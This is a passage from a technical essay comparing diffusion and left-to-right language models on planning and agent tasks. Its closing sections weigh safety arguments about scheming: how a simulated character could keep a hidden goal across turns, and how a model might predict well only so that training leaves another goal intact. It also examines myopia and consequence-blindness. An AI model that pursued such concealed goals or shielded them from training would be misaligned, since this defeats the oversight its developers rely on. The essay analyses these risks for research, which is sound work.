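| 2 | 0.9957 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 0.7555 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.3555 | about 0.04 |

The averages include easy positions, such as the start and the goal, which the model can copy from the prompt. A path is correct only if every position is correct, so no more than about 4% of paths can have been correct at eight positions per step.

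To fill in eight positions at once from the goal, the model has to trace eight edges in a single pass, which it can't do reliably. It also began to fill in nodes from the start of the path, but got most of them wrong. Trainin and colleagues take these attempts as a sign that the model had learned something about longer searches, but not precisely enough to use. Overall, they conclude that the diffusion model found "a highly efficient computational shortcut" and did not learn to look ahead.

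### Is choosing a good order a form of planning?

The model used the 2 and the 7 to choose the 8, which comes before them in the finished text. That counts as lookahead under the definition given at the start, but the model didn't have to anticipate anything, because the 2 and the 7 were already on the canvas when it chose the 8.

People also commonly plan by working backwards. Someone who has to be at the airport by nine might work out that they need the eight o'clock train, and so a taxi at half past seven. We would call this planning even if working backwards is a shortcut.

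The diffusion model's version is more limited because it never compares one order with another. The software fills in whichever position the model is most confident about, which on a star graph is the next node back from the goal. People often start a crossword the same way, with the easiest clues and no plan for the whole grid. The rule works well when solving the easy parts of a problem makes the hard parts easier. If every part is ambiguous, there is no good place to start, and Trainin and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion models keep any advantage on such problems.

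A diffusion model can choose the order in which it writes the steps of a plan, but not the order in which they happen. It can draft the last day of a trip first, but the traveller still has to begin with the first day. Reverse-order decoding could help an agent draft a plan, but not when the agent has to see the result of one action before it can choose the next.

### Why order isn't the whole explanation

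*Beyond Autoregression* gives some evidence that diffusion models can also learn real lookahead. Its path-finding task has one false branch, which can split from the correct path at different points. The planning distance is the number of nodes a model must look ahead from the fork to tell the branches apart. The task is symmetric, so writing the answer backwards only changes which forks are hard.

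The researchers trained several small models on 50,000 examples. The left-to-right model was reliable only at distances of 0 and 1, and a model trained on reversed answers was reliable only at 4 and 5. The diffusion model solved every distance. Larger left-to-right models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, still didn't solve them all. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved every distance after fine-tuning, but it had also been pre-trained, so its size may not be the reason.

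These scores alone don't rule out a clever order, since the diffusion model could have started wherever the path was easiest, as it did on the two-sided star. The training loss is more informative. A text of N tokens gives a left-to-right model N prediction problems, one for each token. A masked diffusion model may have to predict any token from any selection of the others, which gives

$$N \times 2^{N-1}$$

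problems. For a path of five nodes, that is 80 instead of 5.

Some of these problems are much harder than the ones a left-to-right model faces. Citing *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025), a study of token order in masked diffusion, Trainin and colleagues say that diffusion training makes a model learn a harder class of problems. But many of the 80 problems are easier, because nodes after the missing one are visible. *Beyond Autoregression* argues that practice on the easy versions helps the model learn the hard ones. At a planning distance of 3, the researchers hid everything after the fork, so the diffusion model had exactly the information a left-to-right model has. Its loss was still lower than the left-to-right model's.

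If that holds more widely, the diffusion model had become better at making the forward choice as well as at avoiding it. This fits Frydenlund's explanation of the star graph failures, in which models learn the full search by building up from shorter ones. It doesn't contradict Trainin and colleagues' version with only the first node, because the model there was never trained on the shorter searches.

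The arithmetic puzzle Countdown gives stronger evidence. One problem is to turn 97, 38, 3 and 17 into 14, which takes three equations: 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42 and 42 / 3 = 14. The researchers trained left-to-right and diffusion models with 85 million parameters each, and also tried the diffusion model with a single denoising step. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Four numbers | Five numbers |
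|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion, one step | 75 | 12.7 |
| Diffusion, full number of steps | 91.5 | 46.6 |

When a diffusion model generates its answer in one step, it predicts every token at once, so it can't benefit from an easier order. It has to work out the whole solution in a single forward pass, which counts as lookahead. One-step generation accounts for 29 of the 46 percentage points by which diffusion beat left-to-right generation on puzzles with four numbers, but only about 8 of 41 on puzzles with five. Diffusion's advantage on the harder puzzles therefore depends much more on refining the answer over several steps.

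The order of those steps mattered less than the star graphs suggest. When the software filled in positions at random instead of easiest first, accuracy on four numbers fell from 91.5% to 85.6%. The diffusion model's training gave extra weight to hard tokens, but a model trained without any reweighting still solved 82.1% of the puzzles in random order. Trainin and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned no lookahead therefore seems right for long paths, where one pass can't trace all the edges, but it doesn't apply to a puzzle with three short equations.

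The left-to-right model's mistakes suggest that it didn't look far enough ahead. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. Only the third equation is false. Overall, it made arithmetic errors in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of third equations. In what the researchers call the "regretful compromise", the model chooses a bad first move, can no longer reach the target, and writes a false equation with the target as its answer.

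The difference was even larger on Sudoku, where a model that writes cell by cell has to fill the top-left corner before it has worked out the rest of the grid. A diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every test puzzle, while a fine-tuned LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%.

### Puzzles and trips with full-size models

Each of these models learned a single task, either from scratch or through fine-tuning. Tests of general-purpose models are closer to practical use but harder to interpret.

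*Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares a diffusion model with Qwen2.5 7B, the left-to-right model that supplied its starting weights. Dream scored 16.0 on Countdown against Qwen's 6.2, and 81.0 on Sudoku against 21.0. On trip planning, which requires arranging visits to several cities using the direct flights available, Dream scored 17.8 against 3.6. Qwen did slightly better on some general tests, including a broad test of knowledge (71.9 against 69.5).

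This comparison is unusually close because the two models have the same size and design. But Dream's training added 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code, which could explain some of its advantage. LLaDA's results make that explanation less likely. LLaDA was trained from scratch on far less text than Qwen2.5, yet Ye and colleagues found that it also beat Qwen on the planning tasks, scoring 13.2 on Countdown and 46.0 on Sudoku.

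Trainin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer models, testing two diffusion models, Dream and DiffusionGemma, against Gemma 4, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. They gave each model a few worked examples but no extra training. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and Sudoku. On trip planning, Dream was competitive, but DiffusionGemma scored well below the others, apparently in large part because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answers.

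Trainin and colleagues rightly don't treat these results as a causal comparison. The models differ in size and training data, and only some had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and write out its reasoning. The Sudoku test had only 100 puzzles, and Dream had 24 tokens for each answer, too few to write out a standard grid of 81 cells.

Other tests give quite different results. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) gave three-number Countdown puzzles to LLaDA and to LLaMA 3.1, a left-to-right model of the same size, and each solved 19.1%. On four-by-four Sudoku grids, LLaDA solved between 7% and 12%, depending on the answer length allowed, far below the 46.0% that Ye and colleagues report. The two studies used different versions of LLaDA and different prompts, so scores on these puzzles seem to depend heavily on the prompt.

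DiffusionGemma can revise every cell of a full-size Sudoku in any order, which clearly suits the puzzle, but this didn't help until the model had learned how the cells constrain each other. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the released model solved 0.00% of the puzzles and used about 41 denoising steps on average, almost all that it was permitted. After light fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84.40% in about 11 steps.

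### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

If diffusion gave a model better lookahead in general, you might expect DiffusionGemma to beat Gemma 4 on difficult reasoning. It doesn't. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares three ways of running closely related weights. These scores are with written reasoning switched on:

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
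|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Retail (agent tasks) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (agent tasks) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |

On 19 of the 20 benchmarks, DiffusionGemma did worse in diffusion mode than when the same weights were used to generate text from left to right. The exception was a test of following instructions, where diffusion mode led by 0.2 points.

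Using the same weights removes any difference in size or training data, but the comparison still isn't even. Google DeepMind attributes the gap to the short conversion from a left-to-right model, the emphasis on finishing in few steps, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4. A model of this size trained for diffusion from the start might do better.

Written reasoning may also reduce the value of working in a different order. A left-to-right model that reasons first can work backwards from a goal in its reasoning, then write its answer forwards. Without written reasoning, the gap between DiffusionGemma's two modes on AIME shrank from 15.1 points to 6.7, and diffusion moved ahead on LiveCodeBench, with 60.6 against 58.3. These results fit the idea that diffusion helps most when a model can't reason in writing first. However, the gap grew slightly on another programming test. Written reasoning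 was also the skill that DiffusionGemma took longest to learn, which may be another explanation for the results.

### Can a diffusion model supply its own plan?

St Sauver gave a diffusion model a plan and measured how much it helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model that writes left to right, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, without seeing the official answers. A plan might be to work out how many eggs are produced each day, subtract the ones eaten and find what remains. St Sauver put the same plans into the prompts of LLaDA and LLaMA 3.1.

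Error rates fell by 47.5% for the diffusion model LLaDA (from 24.4% to 12.8%) and by 31.7% for the left-to-right model LLaMA (from 18.0% to 12.3%). To check whether weaker models simply gain more from help, St Sauver also tested a compressed version of LLaMA whose starting score was close to LLaDA's. Its error rate fell by 26.5%, but compression had also made it prone to repeating itself, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

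St Sauver's explanation is that diffusion models have a coordination problem. A left-to-right model can build each step on the one before, but LLaDA starts with the whole answer masked and has to make distant parts of it consistent. A fixed plan that every position can attend to would help with this. The attention weights fit this explanation. At the first denoising step, the plan made up 24% of the text but received 43% of the attention, and its share of the attention fell as the answer filled in. However, misleading plans and even random words also drew extra attention at first, so this doesn't show that the plan gave the model useful guidance.

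LLaDA also didn't gain more than LLaMA on every task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, LLaDA gained 12.8 points and LLaMA gained 1.3. On harder mathematics, LLaDA gained 6.0 points and LLaMA gained 6.6, and on Countdown both gained 12.1.

The author of the plan made a large difference to LLaDA's score on GSM8K:

| Who wrote the plan | LLaDA's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.6 |
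| LLaDA itself | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2 |

LLaDA's own plan made no measurable difference, although it was just as visible and fixed as Claude's. This suggests that the lack of a fixed point to organise around on its canvas wasn't LLaDA's only problem. LLaDA seems to have needed a good plan more than a stable one, and much of the improvement with Claude's plan probably came from Claude's stronger reasoning. Plans by LLaMA, which writes left to right, made LLaDA slightly worse, so writing token by token isn't enough to make a model of this size a useful planner. St Sauver didn't test whether LLaMA benefits from its own plans, which would show whether the failure is particular to diffusion.

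Tests with altered plans support the same conclusion. LLaDA scored 86.9% with Claude's intact plans. When a plan described a wrong approach, accuracy fell to 59.3%, well below the score with no plan. When it kept the right approach but contained altered numbers, accuracy was 74.5%, close to the score with no plan. Altering the numbers removed the whole benefit of the plan, so LLaDA evidently depended on Claude for some of the details as well as the general approach. St Sauver instead concludes from the closeness of those two scores that LLaDA follows the strategy and ignores the values.

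The kind of problem may explain why diffusion did so well on star graphs and needed so much help here. A star graph prompt includes the goal, and a Sudoku grid contains fixed cells to work from. A school mathematics problem usually asks for an unknown number, and each step needs the result of the step before. The easy order is then roughly left to right, so a diffusion model gains little from being free to use another one. That freedom can even hurt, as the results on similar problems in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* showed. LLaDA improved by 3.7 points when St Sauver doubled its denoising steps, so some of its errors came from filling in too much at once, but this was less than a third of the gain from Claude's plans.

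## How far can a plan reach beyond one block of text?

Most of the puzzles in these tests have answers that fit on a single canvas. DiffusionGemma's canvas holds 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, so an agent on a long task has to spread its work over many canvases.

### What crosses from one canvas to the next

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, once a canvas is finished, the model reads its tokens with ordinary left-to-right attention and adds their keys and values to the cache. It then starts denoising a new canvas of random tokens, and it can't go back and revise the finished one.

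The published algorithm sets the self-conditioning vectors to zero before the first denoising step, so they apparently don't cross the boundary between blocks. This fits the description by Engels and colleagues, in which the software appends the finished tokens to the prompt, then samples a new canvas from the longer prompt. The activations from the denoising steps seem to be lost too, because the model computes the new cache entries from the finished tokens alone.

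If only tokens pass from one canvas to the next, the recovery claim applies again at each boundary. Within a canvas, a diffusion model can use a token to shape the surrounding text and then replace it, which a left-to-right model cannot do. Suppose it is writing a mystery, and an early denoising step randomly puts "butler" in one position. The model adjusts the nearby clues to fit, and a later step replaces "butler" with "someone". The model can reliably continue this plan in the next canvas only if the clues still point to the butler. If they fit the gardener equally well, the model cannot recover its earlier choice from the text.

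### A path split across two blocks

Trainin and colleagues tested how a block boundary affects the order in which a diffusion model fills in its answer. Their model wrote paths through star graphs with two arms of ten nodes, in two blocks of five. It had filled in the whole path backwards from the goal when writing it as a single block. With two blocks, it wrote the first forwards, then started the second at the goal and worked mostly backwards.

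They explain that information from the goal's side is unavailable during the first block. The goal is still in the prompt, but the model doesn't have the chain of nodes leading back from it, which it would otherwise have written first. To choose the right arm, it has to trace eight edges back from the goal without writing any of them down, which is the same problem a left-to-right model faces.

Trainin and colleagues report the order for this test but not the accuracy, so we don't know how often the model chose the wrong arm. A model that picked an arm at random would be wrong half the time. After a wrong choice, its second block might still follow the correct arm back from the goal, and the finished path would then jump between arms at the boundary between the blocks.

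Something similar should happen in ordinary writing. If the conclusion of a report falls three canvases after the introduction, a diffusion model has to write the introduction before drafting the conclusion.

### A 10,000-token episode

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens in the course of a task. A left-to-right model commits to a token 10,000 times. A model with 256-token canvases needs 40 of them, since 10,000 / 256 is about 39.1. At DiffusionGemma's average of about 12 steps per canvas, that makes

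$$40 \times 12 = 480$$

denoising steps, plus 39 passes to read finished canvases into the cache. The technical report's measurements are of the same order. DiffusionGemma averaged 435 forward passes for 9,062 tokens on a set of hard reasoning problems, and 960 passes for 11,622 tokens on competitive programming.

The diffusion model therefore makes 40 irreversible commitments instead of 10,000, but each one covers many more tokens. If a left-to-right model makes a fatal mistake on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it has a 37% chance of finishing without one. A diffusion model does equally well if about 97.5% of its canvases are free of fatal mistakes:

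$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.9753^{40} \approx 0.37$$

That is the same error rate per token. Grouping tokens into canvases does not help by itself, and diffusion does better only if the model uses its denoising steps to find and fix mistakes that a left-to-right model would keep.

The figure of 40 also assumes that the agent fills every canvas. An agent that makes 100 tool calls of 100 tokens each has to stop after every call, so it would need 100 canvases, each less than half full. At 12 denoising steps per canvas, that is 1,200 steps. When actions are this short, the number of commitments depends on how many actions the agent takes and hardly at all on canvas size.

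### Heads, canvases, written plans and files

Agents can keep a plan for longer than one canvas. In *DLLM Agent*, Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a research agent with a context limit of 32,000 tokens, enough for 125 full canvases. The agent could also read and write files, which remain available after the text that produced them has left the context.

| Where the plan is | How far it can reach | What limits it |
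|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction head | A few tokens, typically up to 8 | The head predicts tokens but doesn't store a plan |
| Canvas | 256 tokens in DiffusionGemma | Only the finished tokens carry over |
| Plan written in the context | The whole context window | The software may shorten or delete old text |
| Notes file | Until someone deletes the file | The agent has to save the plan and remember to open it |

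A written plan suits a diffusion model because every position on a new canvas can attend to it from the first denoising step, as in St Sauver's experiments with plans in the prompt. A left-to-right model can also use a written plan or a file. Diffusion extends how much of a draft a model can revise from one token to one canvas, but beyond that canvas both kinds of model depend on what they have written down.

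### Why an agent has to wait for tool results

When an agent runs a test, the result isn't available until the test has finished. A diffusion model could draft the tool call, a result and the next three actions on one canvas, but those actions would be based on a made-up result. The software has to stop generation after the call, run the tool and add the real result to the context before the model can sensibly choose its next action.

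Zhen and colleagues' agent works this way. At each turn, the model reads a fixed history of earlier actions and results, and applies diffusion only to the next action. Ordinary diffusion training corrupts whole sequences and lets tokens in the same block attend to each other in both directions, so a tool call in an agent's transcript could attend to the reply that came after it. Zhen and colleagues prevented this in training by corrupting only the action and blocking its attention to later parts of the transcript.

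A model can prepare for several results by writing a conditional plan, such as "if the test fails, check the parser". These plans grow quickly. Five tool calls with four possible results each can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences, and a web search has far more than four possible results. The model can also send several calls at once if none depends on another's result. With either method, it still has to run the tools to learn what they return, whatever order it generates tokens in.

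### How diffusion models perform as agents

The most discouraging results come from Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*. They compared four diffusion models with two left-to-right models of similar size. One set of tasks took place in simulated environments, where the agent did household chores, ran science experiments or moved around a grid. Another required calls to software tools, some of them over several turns. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

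| Model | Simulated environments | Tool use over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (left to right) | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| Ministral-8B (left to right) | 31.8 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B (diffusion) | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| dLLM-Var 8B (diffusion) | 2.0 | 0.0 |

In the simulated environments, the diffusion models often fell into retry loops, repeating an action that had already failed. In the tool tests, most of them produced calls that the software couldn't parse more often than the left-to-right models did. Automatic repairs didn't help much. With three kinds of repair combined, 21% of the outputs could be parsed and only 14% were correct.

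A model stuck in a retry loop is failing to pursue its goal. The error message is in the context, so trying something else doesn't require a hidden plan or much lookahead.

Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, attribute the loops to the way masked diffusion models fill the positions with the most confident predictions first. After a failure, the next action is uncertain, but the failed action is already in the context and is easy to copy. The model therefore fills in the old action without comparing it properly with the alternatives.

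They describe the effect as a distortion of the model's probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s, u) \propto \mu(a \mid s, u)\, e^{\varepsilon(s, a)}$$

Here u is the task, s is the history and a is a possible action. π is the probability the model gives that action, and μ is the probability it would give if it took the history into account correctly. The factor e^ε(s, a) is large for actions that stand out in the history. Qiu and colleagues assume this factor doesn't depend on the task. To test this, they took 208 situations in which an agent had just failed and replaced its goal with ten others. LLaDA's probabilities barely changed, and the model still favoured the failed action.

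Their remedy is to have the model predict the task from the action instead of the action from the task. The agent proposes 20 actions, and for each one the software masks the task description and measures how well the model can reconstruct it from the history and the action. The distortion raises an action's probability by the same factor under every task, so it cancels when the model compares tasks, leaving a measure of how strongly the action points to the real task.

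This raised LLaDA's success rate on household chores from 8.71% to 16.17% at one sampling temperature. The average success rate rose in 13 of 16 comparisons across two models, four sets of tasks and two temperatures. These results support the explanation, but the agents still failed most of their tasks. This may be partly because the method can choose only among actions that the distorted model has generated. Qiu and colleagues tested only masked models, so it isn't clear whether uniform diffusion models like DiffusionGemma have the same problem.

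### Is diffusion or training to blame?

Lu and colleagues blame parallel writing, which they think weakens the dependence of each step on the ones before. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models also differed in training. Dream, for example, started from Qwen2.5, while the left-to-right model it was compared with was the newer Qwen3. The sampling method also affected results, and a different one raised Fast-dLLM's success on household chores from 3.3% to 10.4%.

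Zhen and colleagues made a closer comparison. They took a left-to-right model and a diffusion model from the same 7-billion-parameter family, and fine-tuned both on the same records of agents at work. Each then answered 110 questions that required searching the Chinese-language web:

| | Left to right | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
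| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Episodes with an unreadable tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Episodes with an explicit overall plan | 38% | 62% |

The diffusion agent was also more than 30% faster. Zhen and colleagues conclude that diffusion encourages a model to settle on a plan early. That is possible, but the left-to-right agent used almost all of its 15 allowed turns on most questions, and the diffusion agent may just have stopped sooner, whether or not it had a good answer. Its confidence also predicted whether it was right less reliably than the left-to-right agent's did.

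The paper also reports that the left-to-right agent did better on questions where each fact leads to the next, and that the diffusion agent did better on questions that combine several constraints. This matches the results on puzzles, but each agent answered only about 17 questions correctly, so the differences between question types depend on a few answers. The evidence for the training changes described above is also limited, since removing either one lowered accuracy from 15.5% to 14.5%, a difference of one question.

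The tie suggests that training on agents' work can close much of the gap that Lu and colleagues found. But the left-to-right agent did too poorly to leave room for a large gap, which makes the tie less convincing.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are a stronger pair. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* tests them on tau2-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. These are the average scores across the three:

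| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 46.2 | 56.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 47.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 54.7 | 68.2 |

With written reasoning, Gemma 4 scored 12.0 points higher than DiffusionGemma in diffusion mode, and 7.8 points higher than DiffusionGemma writing from left to right. About two thirds of the loss therefore comes from the conversion's changes to the weights, and a third from writing by diffusion. The gap was smallest on airline requests, where diffusion mode scored 69.0 and Gemma 4 scored 76.0. On telecoms requests, written reasoning raised Gemma 4's score by 8.8 points but lowered DiffusionGemma's score in diffusion mode by 3.9.

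So a diffusion model can be a competent agent, and the near-total failures of the four smaller models aren't typical of the method. But none of these evaluations shows a diffusion model completing more tasks than a comparable left-to-right model, and its clearest advantage is speed.

### Writing the plan left to right and the rest by diffusion

Some systems divide the work between diffusion and left-to-right models. Lu and colleagues found that diffusion models were more useful for supporting a left-to-right agent, for example by summarising its memory or selecting tools, than for controlling the task.

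Israel, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Planned Diffusion*, combine both in a single model, which they made by fine-tuning Dream:

1. The model writes a plan from left to right. For each part of the answer, the plan gives a topic of up to three words and a length, such as "definition" and 30 tokens.
2. The software sets aside that many masked positions for each part.
3. The model fills in all the parts at the same time by diffusion.
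4. If a later part needs details from an earlier one, the plan includes a marker that makes the model wait for the earlier part before it continues planning.

The time this takes depends on the longest part. At one denoising step per token, writing parts of 30, 50 and 60 tokens at the same time takes 60 steps after the plan is written, instead of 140 for writing them one after another. On 805 general requests, Planned Diffusion averaged 160 steps, compared with 367 for left-to-right writing, but each step took longer, so it was only 1.27 times as fast. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of the left-to-right version 49.2% of the time. Ordinary diffusion with one step per token did better, at 52.6%, but took 25 times as long as left-to-right writing.

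The model did much worse without topics in its plans. When Israel and colleagues trained a version whose plans gave only lengths, the win rate fell from 46.65% to 23.33%. Removing the waiting markers instead lowered it only to 42.96%. These versions had less training than the main one. A few words per part were evidently enough to keep the parts from repeating or contradicting each other.

The plan is also rigid, because the model can't change the length of a part once it has started to fill it in. Halving the planned lengths or increasing them by half made the answers worse. The software also removes the plan from the finished answer. If only that answer goes into the context for the next turn, the model has to work out its earlier plan from the text.

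## Which safety arguments depend on the obstacle, and do they hold?

A model that has to work out its plan again from the text seems badly suited to long-term scheming. The most direct safety argument based on this idea has three steps:

1. A language model computes each token afresh, as a likely continuation of the text so far.
2. Nothing outside the text stores a goal.
3. So a character that the model writes, such as a chatbot's assistant, can't carry a concealed plan over many steps.

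The first two steps resemble a view that the online writer Janus made popular in the essay "Simulators". *janus simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that earlier writers had sorted imagined AI systems into agents that pursue a goal unprompted, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, Janus argued that models like GPT are instead simulators, and that the people in their text are characters they simulate. On this view, a model can simulate characters with opposite aims without sharing any of them, much as the laws of physics govern people without sharing their aims. A character can also vanish as soon as the scene changes.

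Janus didn't take the third step, though, and described simulated characters as capable of planning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, start from a similar view but come close to the opposite conclusion. They treat a pre-trained model as a predictor that infers which hidden facts would make a text likely, then predicts what follows from them. If a text begins with a researcher starting a project and skips to the result a year later, the model has to estimate what happened in between. People have long-term aims, so a good predictor of people needs some machinery for long-term planning. One of their main worries is that a model asked for very capable work will predict what a dangerous AI would write.

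### How a simulated character can keep a plan

The first step of the argument is roughly true, but a likely continuation of a schemer's words is more scheming. If g stands for a character's hidden goal, an ideal predictor computes

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_g p(g \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g)$$

Suppose a model is writing a negotiator's lines, and one in ten negotiators in its training data is secretly stalling. Stalling negotiators ask for another meeting 60% of the time, and honest ones 20% of the time. The probability that the character is stalling starts at 10%. It rises to 25% if the software happens to sample a request for another meeting, to 50% after a second request, and to 75% after a third. The character becomes more likely to go on stalling with each request, even though the model never stored a decision to stall.

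A careful reader could draw the same inference, so this plan is only partly concealed. Now suppose the dishonest negotiators behave like the honest ones until the last day, when they walk out. The text before then contains no evidence of the secret, so the model can't carry it forward. On the last day, an ideal predictor still has the character walk out 10% of the time, as in the training data. By the chain rule, whole conversations have the same probabilities as if each character had held a secret from the start. Nobody could tell the difference within a single conversation with an ideal predictor, though Baldelli and colleagues exposed their hangman hosts by splitting one conversation into several branches.

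The second step leaves out the weights, which the model uses for every token of every conversation. They don't change during a conversation, so they can't record a choice the model makes there, but training can put a lasting preference into them. A model with such a preference could repeatedly work out the same plan from the same situation. Hubinger and colleagues include among the possible internal structures of a language model an agent that has some goal other than prediction and predicts well only so that training doesn't change that goal. A more ordinary example is the assistant character of a commercial chatbot, which developers train into the weights so that it appears whatever the user writes.

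Treating everything a model does as the work of a character is also a problem, because predicting text can require problem-solving that none of the people in the text did. Suppose someone computes a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that is very hard to reverse) of a password and pastes it into a document just before the password. The writer already had the password, but a model reading from left to right would have to recover it from the hash, and simulating the writer wouldn't help. A limit on what characters can do is therefore not automatically a limit on the model.

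This argument had already failed for left-to-right models, and multi-token prediction doesn't change that. Diffusion weakens the argument a little further, because a model can use a token to shape the rest of a canvas and then replace that token. The limit on random private choices still applies to all three kinds of model, wherever only finished text passes from one output to the next.

### Three meanings of "myopia"

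Other safety arguments rely on the idea that language models are myopic, or short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) separates three properties that people use this word for:

- **Cognitive myopia** means not thinking about later text at all.
- **Value myopia**, or prediction myopia, means caring only about the accuracy of the next prediction, and so never giving up accuracy now for accuracy later.
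- **Consequence-blindness** means choosing an output without regard to its effects on the world, including its effects on what the model will have to predict next.

The table shows which of these properties each kind of training encourages when the training text is fixed and the model had no part in writing it.

| | Next-token training | Multi-token prediction | Diffusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
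| Cognitive myopia | No | No, the loss scores later tokens directly | No, the model predicts the whole canvas |
| Value myopia | No, because of attention | No, the heads share one trunk | No clear meaning within a canvas |
| Consequence-blindness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cognitive myopia, the idea that a left-to-right model can't think ahead, is the easiest to dismiss. Training scores only the next token, but working out how an opponent will reply helps a model predict a strong chess player's next move. The rhyme experiments found this kind of lookahead in ordinary models, so any safety argument that assumes cognitive myopia had failed before the new methods arrived. But a model can think ahead solely to predict the next token, like thinking of "apple" in order to write "an", so this lookahead is weak evidence about whether a model would scheme.

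### Why training trades present accuracy for later accuracy

Value myopia fails for a less obvious reason. Wu and colleagues treat the weights at each position as if they were separate, and write the training signal as

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Here θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j is the loss at position j. The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. The terms with j > i come from later predictions, through attention, and train position i to compute things that will be useful later. A text of three tokens has three terms of each kind. Myopic training, which Wu and colleagues used to measure pre-caching, drops the terms with j > i.

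A model with limited capacity may have to choose between predicting the next token well and preparing for later ones. If the next token is easy, the model can use most of its capacity on a harder one further on, and training will favour this even if the easy prediction gets slightly worse. A model with unlimited capacity could do both fully.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the Eiffel Tower as an example. Experiments on factual recall suggest that a model retrieves the tower's location as soon as it reads the name, although the next word is probably just "is". The model may be preparing for later words, or this may be the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues described, since the same weights also handle sentences in which the location does come next. Myopic training gives more direct evidence. The post describes informal tests on four ordinary and four myopic models, ranging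 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The myopic models did almost as well at the smallest size and fell further behind as size increased. The post gives no figures, but the pattern matches what Wu and colleagues found.

Multi-token prediction makes the trade-off explicit because several heads share one trunk. The poorer results of Gloeckle and colleagues' small models may be a sign that the heads were competing for capacity. In a diffusion model, the positions on a canvas also compete for capacity, but none of them is the present or the future, so the question of value myopia arises only between canvases.

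The claim that a model never gives up accuracy on its current prediction to improve later ones was therefore already false for left-to-right models. This trade-off affects how a model uses its computation, but it doesn't create an incentive to write a different word to make the rest of the text easier to predict.

### Why anticipating text isn't the same as steering it

The fruit example shows why. Text that continues with "a", as 60% of it does, is easier to predict, because "pear" always follows. After "an", the model still has to choose between two fruits. Suppose the model exaggerated the probability of "a" to make its own life easier:

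| | Honest prediction | Exaggerated prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "a" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average loss on "a" or "an" | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Average loss on the fruit | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The exaggeration raises the loss by 0.31 and has no benefit, because "an" appears 40% of the time in the training text whatever the model predicts. Adding a second prediction head doesn't change this. The second head is scored on the fruit named in that same fixed text, so it rewards the model for anticipating "apple" but gives it no reason to avoid "an".

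A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a more elaborate example. Suppose a model has to write the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. The part that writes the second number is too small to compute it from scratch, but could add the ninth number, 34, to the tenth. The part that writes the first number could pass along the 34 by writing 55.0000000000034. Training will never teach this trick, because when the model predicts the second number, its input contains the 55 from the training text rather than its own output. The extra digits would also count as an error.

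Teacher forcing reveals the middle of the path on star graphs, but it also keeps a model's own outputs from affecting what it has to predict next. Teacherless training and parallel prediction heads avoid revealing the path and keep this protection, because neither feeds the model's output back to it. Lookahead can therefore improve without the model losing its consequence-blindness.

Diffusion training on fixed text works the same way, because the model is rewarded only for restoring the original and can't lower its loss by simplifying the passage. Self-conditioning is a possible exception, because it feeds the model's earlier predictions back in as input. If the training signal from the later step could flow back through those predictions, it would reward the model for shaping them to make the later step easier, much like the extra digits in the Fibonacci example. Blocking that signal during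 training removes the reward.

The argument from consequence-blindness still holds when multi-token prediction or diffusion replaces next-token training, because it depends on who wrote the text and when, not on whether the model writes one token at a time.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

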